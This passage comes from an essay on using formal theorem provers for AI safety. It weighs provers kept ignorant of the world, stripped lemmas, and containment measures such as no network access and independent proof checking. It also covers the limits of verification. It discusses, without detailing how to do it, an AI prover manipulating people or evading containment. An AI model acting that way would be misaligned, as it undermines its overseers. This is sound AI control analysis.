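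Nobody has yet built a prover that has this little knowledge of the world and is also strong across all of mathematics. Giving the same problems to a general model doesn't provide this protection, however abstract the problems are, because that model already has knowledge of the world from its training.

### Stripped lemmas

The safety argument holds for stripped lemmas if each lemma is about quantities or shapes rather than a computer or a person, each task goes to a fresh copy of the prover, and developers don't train later versions on the old tasks. The prover would then know that certain inequalities matter to somebody, but it could hardly use that to manipulate anyone, and it would have no particular reason to think about machines.

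Christiano's objection still applies here, so users should treat ignorance as an extra layer of safety with a limited life.

The arrangement is worth the trouble for problems like the ACAS X theorem. It also suits problems where people want an independent check, since a prover that has no information about the lemma's purpose can't be biased toward a particular answer to the original question.

### Full verification of a deployed system

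When an AI is given the specification of a complete operating system, network or vehicle, its ignorance of the world can no longer be the main argument for safety. The specification describes a computer, often an attacker and sometimes the people involved, and the AI needs most of these details to write the proof. The user should assume that the AI knows everything in the file and whatever a capable reader could infer from it. The precautions should therefore be ones that would also contain a knowledgeable AI: it has no network access or tools, independent kernels check its proofs, and people decide what the theorem should be.

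Once these precautions are in place, a weak ignorant prover has little advantage over a strong general one. The ignorant prover would still lack detailed knowledge of psychology, which is some protection against manipulation. But Kumar and Garrabrant think AI designers should choose early between modelling people very well and not modelling them at all. A prover that picks up fragments of human behaviour from its specifications falls between these two options. It may know enough about people to predict some of their mistakes, but far too little to notice when a requirement omits something they care about.

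Users should also not expect too much from the finished proof. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to show that faults inside the landing software would not make it fail. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk in a Mars mission, and about half of all such missions have failed. If each failure had a single cause, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 per cent to 40. One critic replied that Dickson attacks broader claims than the proposals make, and that narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that can't produce certain pathogens, are more realistic.

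The narrower goals are also the ones that people can specify. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* suggests that once engineers have a good formal specification, verifying a system is "not difficult, merely expensive", but that systems with a natural specification are a tiny and unrepresentative niche. Requirements such as "cause no harm" are at the other extreme. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of a concept as ambiguous as harm must be incomplete. A user who tried to write one would give the prover a long description of what hurts people and still not get a proof that the system is harmless.
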